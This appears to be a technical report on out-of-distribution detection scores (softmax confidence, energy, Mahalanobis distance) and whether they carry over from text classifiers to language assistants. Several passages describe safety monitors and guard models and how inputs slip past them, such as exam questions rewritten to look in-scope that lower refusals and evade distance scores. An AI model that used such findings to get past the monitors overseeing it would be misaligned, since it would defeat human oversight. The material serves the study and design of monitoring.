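# Classifier out-of-distribution scores applied to instruction-tuned language assistants

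## The three classifier scores and how they are judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than some reference distribution, usually the model's training data. For example, a program that sorts bank customers' messages into "lost card", "balance" and "transfer" will put a question about visas for Peru into one of those three categories, because it has no others. An OOD detector computes a number, the OOD score, for each message and compares it with a threshold. Messages on the wrong side of it go to a human or get a polite refusal.

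The best-known scores take little extra computation because they use quantities that a classifier already computes: the probability of its top label, the overall size of its outputs, or the position of the input in its internal representation. Researchers designed these scores for models with a fixed list of labels. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write free text instead of choosing from such a list, so it is unclear what the same scores measure there, or whether they measure anything useful. This report describes the classifier versions first because everything after them is an attempt to adapt them to assistants.

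### Softmax probability and energy

A text classifier of the usual kind has two parts. An encoder, often the pretrained network RoBERTa, turns the text $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of several hundred numbers. A final layer turns that vector into one number per label, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function then makes probabilities out of the logits:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

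The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class, $\max_k p(y=k \mid x)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as an OOD score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The lower the top probability, the more likely the input is unfamiliar. They did not trust the probabilities themselves, since their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. They claimed only that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower values than familiar ones, which is enough for a detector to work.

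The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In physics a low energy goes with a common state, so their energy is low for familiar inputs. They flip the sign when they set thresholds, and with the sign flipped the score is

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

so that higher means more familiar. (The full formula has a temperature parameter, which they recommend leaving at 1.)

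Suppose a classifier with three labels produces the logits (6, 1, 0) for an input. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The top probability is 403.4/407.1 = 0.991, and the energy score is the logarithm of 407.1, or 6.01. For a second input with logits (2, 1, 0), the sum is 11.1, the top probability is 0.665 and the energy score is 2.41. The first input is higher on both scores, so it ranks as more familiar on both.

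They disagree about a third input with logits (10, 9, 8). The gaps between its logits are the same as in (2, 1, 0), so the top probability is again 0.665, but the energy score jumps to 10.41. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their level. The exact relation is

$$\log \max_k p(y=k \mid x) = \max_k f_k(x) - S(x)$$

and it contains the case that Liu and colleagues make against softmax. Familiar inputs tend to have both a higher top logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal. They show a pair of images for which this happens. One came from the classifier's own domain of animals and vehicles, the other was a photographed house number. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, practically the same, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

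They also describe energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but this claim is less well supported. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes neither its class probabilities nor the training loss, so ordinary classifier training never directly fixes the overall logit level, which the energy score depends on. This level tends to be higher on familiar inputs, but that is an empirical regularity that has to be checked again in each new setting.

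### Mahalanobis distance

The distance score skips the output layer and works on the vector $h(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the class-conditional version. It needs a reference set, meaning the labelled examples that define what counts as familiar. One runs them all through the encoder, averages the vectors of each label $c$ into a mean $\mu_c$, and pools the deviations from those means into a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The squared distance of a new input is its distance to the nearest mean:

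$$d^2(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Most papers report this square and call it the distance.

The covariance matters because representations spread much more in some directions than in others. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the origin might have variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary, and the second is four.

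If each label's vectors follow a Gaussian and all labels share a covariance, the label probabilities take exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues reason from this that the vectors inside a softmax classifier "might also" be Gaussian. Softmax probabilities don't guarantee Gaussian vectors, as they acknowledge by writing "might". Their better evidence is that assigning each image to the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer. Distance to the nearest mean is appealing for OOD detection because it keeps growing far from the training data, where a softmax probability can still be close to 1 if the input lies well to one side of a decision boundary.

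The method needs enough examples to estimate a covariance over hundreds of dimensions, and it performs poorly when each label has only a handful. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2026) addresses this problem with a corrected (shrinkage) estimate of the covariance.

### The metrics

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well a score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a score indicating more familiarity than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

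An alarm in use needs a threshold, so the scores are also judged by the false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95. This is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better. Some papers reverse the convention. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) sets the threshold to catch 95% of the *unfamiliar* inputs and reports how many familiar ones raise a false alarm. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reports both figures, and for one of its older networks they are 50.7% under the first convention and 31.2% under the second. Below, FPR95 always refers to the first convention.

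Calibration is a separate property: agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is actually right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with a hundred predictions made at confidence 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. To measure it they sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins. This is the expected calibration error:

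$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

If a classifier makes sixty predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 80% right, and forty at confidence 0.6 and gets 60% right, its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Guo and colleagues found that a deep image network was far more confident than it was accurate, and that dividing all its logits by one well-chosen constant (temperature scaling) corrected most of the overconfidence. Not all modern networks are overconfident, although the claim that they are became common after this finding. *VOLTA* (2026) describes later comparisons in which some newer image architectures were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

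A classifier can be well calibrated and discriminate poorly, or the reverse. One that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 for every input has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence a good detector reports ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. So evidence that some kind of training harms calibration does not by itself show that it harms detection.

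Tests also differ in how unfamiliar their inputs are. In a *near shift* the inputs come from a domain similar to that of the training data, and in a *far shift* they come from a clearly different one. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, trained a classifier on seven topics of HuffPost news. They used tweets and other HuffPost topics as near shifts, and reviews of films, hotels and restaurants as far shifts. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (2023) uses "same-domain" for a shift to other topics from the same newspaper and "near" only for a shift to a different news outlet. Both are near shifts under the broader definition used here.

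### What the scores gained on classifiers

Softmax confidence worked fairly well on text from the start, even with very simple models. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative IMDB film reviews, and its top probability separated those reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. The AUROC was only 75% when they trained on fifteen newsgroup subjects and held out five others. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it was 80% against tweets and 61% against weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

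They also separated two tasks that people still confuse. Novelty detection means telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Error detection means telling wrong answers from right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. For the film reviews, the top probability scored 94–95% on novelty and 82% on errors. For the newsgroups, it scored 75% on novelty and 89% on errors. The same number is used for both tasks, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

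Arora and colleagues give a good reason for this. They divide the features of a text into semantic ones, which bear on the label, and background ones, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. A classifier's probabilities depend on the semantic features, so a change in background alone should have little effect on them. They trained RoBERTa on the sentiment of short film-review sentences and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. The AUROC of the top probability was 57.5%, not far above chance, yet accuracy on the Yelp reviews was 94.4%, slightly higher than on the film sentences. The model's confidence was therefore no problem for catching errors, but it left the top probability unable to serve as a detector of unfamiliar text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports that some scores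 did worse than random on the same pair of datasets, and suggests that the longer Yelp reviews may simply contain more cues to the sentiment.

Energy improved on softmax, but the best-known result is for images, and the size of the gain depends on the metric. Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over six unfamiliar image sets, energy lowered FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, the 18-point gain that later papers cite. Average AUROC rose by one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets. Energy evidently helps most near the threshold that FPR95 uses.

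On text, Baran and colleagues found that energy improved on softmax in some tests but not others. With their news classifier, energy raised AUROC from 74.2% to 77.6% on held-out news topics, from 74.8% to 84.8% on tweets and from 96.6% to 99.6% on film reviews. There was no gain under background shift, where a classifier trained on film reviews and tested on Yelp scored 76.0% with softmax and 74.9% with energy. This is about what one would expect, since both scores are computed from the outputs of the same label layer.

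These scores miss many unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 66.5% for the softmax score on fourteen image models trained on ImageNet. This means that a threshold that passes 95% of familiar images also passes about two thirds of unfamiliar ones. The energy score's FPR95 was above 60%, and the rates were also very high for a text classifier.

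Distance scores did better, though much of the gain came from additions to the basic method. Using a CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, Lee and colleagues caught 96% of house-number images with their full method, 55% with the plain Mahalanobis distance, and 32% with softmax. The full method nudges each input slightly in the direction that improves its score, then takes a weighted combination of distances from all layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation examples. Most later work on text uses the plain distance.

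That version was well suited to intent detection, where a dialogue system has to decide which of its supported requests a user is making. Podolskiy and colleagues tested it on CLINC150, a set of requests in 150 intents together with a thousand test requests that fit none of them. With RoBERTa tuned on the intents, the distance raised AUROC from the top probability's 97.1% to 98.4% and lowered FPR95 from 12.5% to 7.3%. Tuning had made the representations almost ideal for this purpose. The means of the 150 intents were at right angles to one another and nearly equal in length, each intent's requests were packed closely around its mean, and unfamiliar requests differed from them in directions not used to represent the intents.

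Without that geometry, the advantage can reverse. On a smaller benchmark, SNIPS, an older convolutional network scored 93.7% with softmax and 87.1% with the distance. Unsupported requests that closely resembled supported ones were hard to detect even with RoBERTa. The system had an intent for sending text messages, and it accepted "read my friend's text message" as a request to send one.

All these detectors used encoders already fine-tuned on the labelled task. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested pretrained RoBERTa without that step. They fitted the class means and covariance on the reference set and used them to measure distances. With newsgroup posts as the reference set, the AUROC was 100.0% on six of seven unfamiliar datasets and 99.0% on the seventh. The table compares three of their results with those from the same encoder after ten rounds of ordinary classifier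 training.

| Reference set and unfamiliar inputs | Softmax, tuned | Energy, tuned | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia (far) | 83.3 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Long film reviews; short film-review sentences | 78.1 | 79.4 | 89.3 | 99.6 |
| HuffPost news; held-out topics (near) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 88.7 | 55.0 |

*AUROC in percent, from Uppaal and colleagues.*

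The last column goes from perfect to nearly useless. Their explanation is that pretraining gives each domain its own cluster. Newsgroup posts and Wikipedia sentences sit in different clusters, so any sensible distance measure separates them, while two topics from one newspaper share a cluster and overlap. Classifier training splits the domain cluster into one cluster per label, which separates neighbouring topics but leaves gaps where inputs from other domains end up. Between one and ten rounds of training, the distance score fell from 96.1% to 94.5% on the far shift and rose from 82.9% to 88.7% on the near shift.

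The "near perfect" results need a further qualification because the far-shift tests are easy. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier to tell pairs of datasets apart, using examples from both. It reached 100% on the film-review pair in the middle row and 72% on a somewhat different split of held-out HuffPost topics. An encoder that separates the film-review pair may therefore be detecting little more than length and vocabulary. Doing so without having seen any unfamiliar examples is still useful, but it gives little reason to expect similar results on inputs that look like the reference set but contain different requests.

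### From classifier to assistant

An assistant, like RoBERTa, is first pretrained on a very large body of text. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the training on example instructions with good answers. Preference tuning then uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgments and train the assistant to produce answers that receive a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Each stage changes the weights, and therefore the logits and internal vectors from which the three scores are computed.

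The finished assistant still has a final layer with logits and a softmax, but the layer has one output for each token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and it produces a new set of outputs at every step of the answer. The top probability therefore measures confidence in the next token. The energy score sums over possible next tokens instead of over labels defined by the reference data. Without labels, the Mahalanobis distance has no class means and must use a single mean for all in-distribution data.

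## What "out of distribution" means for an assistant with no label set

A classifier's label list gives the softmax and energy scores a set of options to compare. It also determines what counts as familiar, because whoever collected the labelled examples was choosing the requests that the program should handle. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, defines out of distribution relative to the model's training set, while the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says the choice of distribution depends on the application. Both definitions refer to the same examples for a program that sorts bank messages, but they differ for an assistant, whose training data is an enormous body of text and whose application may be answering questions about lost cards.

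### The argument for carrying the scores over

The case for using classifier scores on an assistant rests on five premises, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. On classifiers, the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. An AUROC near 50% on the kind of shift that matters would refute this.
2. An assistant computes the same kind of quantity at every token. This would be false of a model with no next-token probabilities or no internal vectors. It is true but useless if the person running the detector can't get at the numbers.
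3. The quantity keeps its meaning when the output is free text. This fails if the score moves with something other than familiarity, such as the number of acceptable ways to word an answer.
4. A reference distribution exists and someone can sample from it. This fails if nobody can obtain examples, or if two reasonable references give opposite verdicts on the same input and nothing in the task decides between them.
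5. Instruction tuning and preference tuning preserve the signal. A lower AUROC on the tuned model than on its base model, with the same inputs and the same reference, would refute this. Worse calibration alone would not.

If a score's premise fails for assistants, the score's record on classifiers gives no reason to expect it to work on them. The score might still work, but only a direct test could give a reason to expect that.

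The classifier results support the first premise well for far shifts but inconsistently for near ones. The second premise seems true of the architecture, and Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) relied on it in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They had LLaMA, a family of open-weight language models, classify sentences by writing out the class name. They then computed softmax and energy from the first token of each class name ("posi" for "positive") and ignored the rest of the vocabulary. This allows a comparison with RoBERTa, but it restores the label list, so it cannot test the third premise.

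The switch to free text affects the Mahalanobis distance less than it affects some other scores, because the distance can be computed from the internal vector of a prompt before the assistant has written anything. However, it depends entirely on the reference set.

### Unfamiliar compared with what

Calling a message to an assistant "out of distribution" says nothing definite until one names the distribution it is compared with. Suppose a customer writes to a bank's assistant in Swahili to say that her card is missing. The message is probably familiar relative to the pretraining data, because large collections of web text include Swahili. It is unfamiliar relative to the post-training data, meaning the instructions, answers and preference judgments of the later stages, if those were all in English. It is very ordinary relative to the requests that the bank intends to serve.

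Pretraining data is the closest match to the classifier definition, but it is also the hardest to use. As Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, it is extremely large and usually unpublished, so they fit their distance score on a model's good answers instead. The model's developer could draw a sample of the pretraining data, but hardly anyone else could.

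Even with access to the training data, it would be hard to find inputs that clearly lie outside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a broad pretraining mixture makes many domains less unusual, although the task, the tools or the safety policy can still change. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the difficulty by training a toy character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 with almost no typos. The experimenters then add typos to a chosen share of the words. Typos are clearly out of distribution for that model, but it is hard to think of a comparable input for a commercial assistant.

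Post-training data is smaller than pretraining data and arguably more relevant, since post-training is where a model learns to behave like an assistant. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) say they believe most safety behaviour comes from post-training, so they count a type of failure that is missing there as new even if the pretraining text describes it somewhere. They built their own restricted training set to be sure of what it left out, because existing models have already had safety training on huge datasets.

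The operator's intended requests are the easiest reference to obtain, because the operator can write examples or collect them from logs. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats the agent's scope as inducing a target distribution and fits its detector only on in-scope requests. But a scope is a rule about which requests to accept, and a sample of accepted requests also has a typical language, length, tone and spelling quality. A detector fitted on the sample will learn all of these along with the rule.

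### Novelty, errors and scope

The choice of reference determines which inputs count as unfamiliar, but an operator may want to detect something else. Novelty detection and error detection were already separate tasks for classifiers. Assistants add scope detection, which means separating requests the operator wants to serve from those it doesn't, whether or not the model could answer them.

The usual reason for wanting novelty detection is that networks do well on data like their training data and worse elsewhere, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) puts it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, infer from this that novelty is only a stand-in, and that a safety monitor should be judged on the errors it catches. If $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer to input $x$ and $f(x)$ is the model's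 answer, the inputs worth accepting are

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

This set changes when the model changes, whereas the set of familiar inputs depends only on the data. (They call everything outside $D_f$ "out of model scope", which is error detection in the terms used here and has nothing to do with an operator's scope.)

Their example is an image classifier that is 93.7% accurate on ordinary test photographs. Its accuracy falls to 80.4% when they double the brightness and to 37.9% at four times the brightness. These figures don't show where "out of distribution" begins. If it begins at doubled brightness, a perfect novelty detector rejects all the doubled images, including the 80.4% the classifier got right, and accepts all the originals, including the 6.3% the classifier got wrong.

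When an input fits none of a classifier's labels, any label the classifier assigns is wrong. A program that sorts bank messages, for example, has no right label for a question about visas, so every such question that the detector catches is an error avoided. An assistant has no label list and may answer the visa question well, so how often novelty leads to error has to be measured. The evidence from classifiers is not encouraging, since *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures.

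The table gives what a perfect detector of each kind would do with three awkward messages to a bank's assistant.

| Message and answer | Novelty alarm | Error alarm | Scope alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest question about overdraft fees, answered with last year's fee | No | Yes | No |
| A lost card reported in Swahili, answered well | Yes, if the reference is English post-training data | No | No |
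| An easy exam question in physics, answered correctly | Only if the reference is the bank's own requests | No | Yes |

No row has the same entry in every column. A score that detected novelty perfectly would still miss the overdraft error, so it would not be enough for an operator who wants to catch mistakes.

The Swahili row closely resembles an experiment by Feng and colleagues, who machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and ran them through a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe. The guard model flagged none of them. They then added a Mahalanobis distance fitted on safe training conversations, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe ones. The combined alarm flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations. This is excellent novelty detection, but a safety alarm that flags nearly every harmless Swahili conversation would be unusable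 for Swahili speakers.

Combining the guard with perplexity instead (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) flagged only 10.9%. A plausible reason is that the language model used to compute perplexity had seen Swahili in pretraining, so its scores partly reflected familiarity with that older data. The two combinations also weight their detectors differently, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the choice of detector alone.

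In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave language models instructions for 21 narrow jobs, then asked 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions that all of these assistants should have refused. Qwen-3 with 235 billion parameters refused 99.3% of them and accepted 99.1% of the requests that belonged to its job. Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters refused 69.7%, and the smaller Llama-3.1 refused only 25.5%. The better models recognised scope from a written policy, without a reference set or threshold, though the study measured refusals rather than OOD scores.

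Refusals fell sharply, to 28.7% for the large Qwen and 4.2% for the large Llama, when Lei and colleagues had another model rewrite the exam questions to look like requests within each assistant's job. In a two-dimensional plot for one of the assistants, the rewritten questions also moved closer to the legitimate ones, so a distance score would probably detect them less reliably too.

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that novelty is a poor guide to scope. It treats 38 of the 77 intents in Banking77, a set of customer requests, as supported and the other 39 as unsupported. A Mahalanobis distance on a language model's internal vectors separated supported from unsupported requests with an AUROC of 70%. At a threshold calibrated on supported requests, it rejected 18% of the unsupported ones. Another language model then reworded 500 supported requests without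 changing what the customer wanted. The distance separated the reworded requests from the originals with an AUROC of 100% and rejected nearly all of the reworded ones.

A bank that used this score to filter requests would reject supported requests in unusual wording and answer most of the requests it meant to block. A language model's style may be easier to detect than a human customer's, so the 100% figure probably overstates the problem. Even so, the score flags unusually worded supported requests more often than unsupported ones, which is the reverse of what a scope detector needs.

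### Do the scores measure the wrong thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises a similar but more general objection. People want to know whether an input came from a different distribution, but a distance score measures whether the input's features are far from those seen in training, and softmax and energy scores measure whether the model is unsure which label to assign. The objection is that these quantities are different in kind from the one people want, so refining the scores will not make them measure it.

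A network trained only to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart need not learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When experimenters showed such a network pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. The same thing happens with text. The experimenters tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with an accuracy of 96.3% on its own dataset, on two other datasets of sentence pairs. The FPR95 of the uncertainty scores was above 95% on one and above 92% on the other.

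A language model might seem to escape the objection, because it estimates the probability of the text itself and not just of a label. But the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on a ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. A model of familiar text supplies only the denominator. The paper illustrates this with numbers on a line, where familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the familiar inputs ranks points by their distance from 0, which works out at an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking points simply by how far right they lie gives 92.1%. The true density does worse because it treats −2 as no less suspicious than +2, although unfamiliar inputs almost never turn up at −2. A density model with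 its mean placed absurdly far to the left would fit the familiar data terribly and produce the better ranking.

The best reply is to concede all of this and point out that nobody knows $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ for inputs that have not yet arrived, so any detector built in advance has to use a proxy. The paper ends by calling for methods that estimate the right probability, but it does not supply one. Some of the failures in this literature also have more mundane causes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which presents its finding as complementary to the objection, traces one near-shift failure to a benchmark that had put a class from the training data into the "unfamiliar" set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

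Asking whether a conversation is far from the examples we have checked can be useful in itself, provided the operator controls those examples. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set for their distance score, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the score still caught as many real failures as before. In use, a person would look at the first few alarms, see that nothing was wrong and extend the reference set.

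This reply works for false alarms, because people notice them. But an unfamiliar input whose internal vector lies among the familiar ones sets off no alarm, so nobody learns that the reference set needs attention. One can defend only the narrower claim that the score finds inputs far from a particular reference set in a particular model's representation. Whether that helps with novelty, errors or scope needs a separate test for each.

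### What each score needs

An assistant may compute the right quantities, but they are of little use to someone who cannot read them. The table lists the minimum access each score requires, including several scores examined in later sections. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a broad background set from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

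| Score | Needed from the model | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, by counting answers | Text of several answers | For the threshold only |
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Log-probability of each token in the text | For the threshold only |
| Top next-token probability | Log-probability of the likeliest token at each step | For the threshold only |
| Token entropy | Log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary (the top 20 give an approximation) | For the threshold only |
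| Energy | Full logits | For the threshold only |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states (internal vectors) | Reference set for the mean and covariance, and for the threshold |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states | The same, plus a background set |

Log-probabilities cannot replace logits in the energy row, because the softmax has already subtracted the energy score from every logit. Even a complete list of log-probabilities is not enough to recover the score.

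Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything in the table, but customers of closed assistants get much less. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes how to call Claude models through OpenAI's software library, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the matching response field empty. Each request returns one answer. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject temperatures below 1, which would make sampling less random. Customers can still compute semantic entropy, but sampling ten answers takes ten requests.

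OpenAI's chat reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports the same of every OpenAI reasoning model since o1-preview. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, another user confirms that requesting the 20 most likely tokens at each step works with GPT-4.1 nano, an older model without reasoning, but OpenAI scheduled that model's shutdown for October 2026. These are users' reports about the GPT-5 generation, and GPT-6 models may behave differently.

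An operator who uses a closed assistant can still run a separate open-weight model over the same conversations and compute any of the scores from that model. The scores then measure how unfamiliar or improbable the text is for the second model. That may be good enough for detecting novelty or checking scope, where the reference set belongs to the operator anyway. It is less reliable for catching errors, because the second model can give a high probability to an answer that had a low probability under the assistant.

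## Softmax confidence: from the probability of a class to the probability of an answer

An assistant is much larger than the classifiers above and also lacks their labels. If softmax confidence fails on an assistant, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible, so it is best to start with an experiment that changes the model and keeps the labels.

### The same labels on a larger model

Liu and colleagues did this with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, reading softmax and energy from the first token of each label name, as described above. For far shifts, the familiar inputs were newsgroup posts or short film-review sentences, and the unfamiliar inputs came from other datasets. For near shifts, they took the banking or the travel requests in CLINC150, treated half of the intents as familiar and held out the rest. They then fine-tuned the smallest model to write the correct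 label after each input and repeated the tests.

| Reference set | Model | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (far) | 65 billion, untuned | 61.6 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| | 7 billion, untuned | 44.1 | 57.1 | 99.7 |
| | 7 billion, tuned | 95.9 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| Banking requests (near) | 65 billion, untuned | 82.3 | 82.6 | 95.1 |
| | 7 billion, untuned | 72.0 | 72.2 | 89.6 |
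| | 7 billion, tuned | 93.6 | 93.0 | 95.8 |

*AUROC in percent, from Liu and colleagues.*

On newsgroup posts, the largest untuned model's softmax score is not much better than chance and its energy score is no better than chance, while the distance score from the same model is perfect. The model's internal vectors separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution text, but its label probabilities don't reflect that separation.

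Liu and colleagues attributed the poor scores to the untuned model's difficulty in producing class names. The prompt contained the input and a marker for the output, with no list of labels and no instruction to classify, so the score in effect compared the probabilities of a few words that the prompt did not ask for. A larger model helped on banking requests but not reliably elsewhere. With film-review sentences as the reference, softmax fell from 90.5% at 7 billion parameters to 77.6% at 65 billion. Energy scored 36.8% on the smaller model, which means it usually ranked unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than the reference sentences.

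Fine-tuning improved both scores, and they improved more the better the model learned the labels. Trained on one newsgroup post per label, the 7-billion-parameter model classified 46% of posts correctly and its softmax AUROC was 75.6%. With ten posts per label, the figures were 80% and 89.3%, and with the whole training set they were 94% and 95.9%. Training for too long could make the softmax and energy scores worse again, as it did for RoBERTa.

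The tuned LLaMA model also beat a tuned RoBERTa on banking requests, with a softmax AUROC of 93.6% against 67.0%. Model size and next-token training therefore do not prevent softmax confidence from working, provided that there are labels and the model has learned them.

Liu and colleagues preferred the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two internal vectors and ignores their lengths. It did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance with plenty of data and far better with very little. Given one newsgroup post per label, it reached 99.1%, while the Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 50% because a single example gives no spread to estimate. They attribute the result to how the models' sentence vectors are arranged. RoBERTa's all point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between sentences, whereas LLaMA's average was about 0.5.

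All of these LLaMA models were base models. Fine-tuning turned one of them into a good classifier, which is still not an assistant.

### The probability of a whole answer

Without labels, the obvious replacement for the probability of a class is the probability of the answer. Each token's probability depends on the prompt $x$ and on the tokens already written, so by the chain rule the probability of an answer $y$ with $L$ tokens is

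$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

This is the sequence probability. It equals the class probability if the answer is a single token and the model puts all its probability on the label tokens.

A classifier's score is the maximum probability over a handful of classes. For a language assistant, the corresponding maximum is over every string the model could write, which is too many to search exhaustively. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes the usual shortcut of picking the most likely token at each step and using the probability of the resulting answer. This "greedy" answer may not be the most likely one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The greedy answer starts with A and has probability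 0.30, but the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36. Still, the paper cites work in which the shortcut did very well in practice.

(Many papers abbreviate the maximum sequence probability as MSP, which is also the usual abbreviation of maximum softmax probability. Two papers reporting "MSP" may have measured quite different things.)

### Long answers look unlikely

Every token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1, so long answers get low scores even when the model assigns each token a high probability. If every token has probability 0.95, a 20-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, while a 200-token answer has a sequence probability of about 0.000035. A threshold low enough to count the longer answer as confident would be useless for short answers.

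Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over tokens before taking the exponential:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)\right) = P(y \mid x)^{-1/L}$$

Lower perplexity means more confidence. Both answers in the example have a perplexity of 1/0.95 = 1.05, as one would want.

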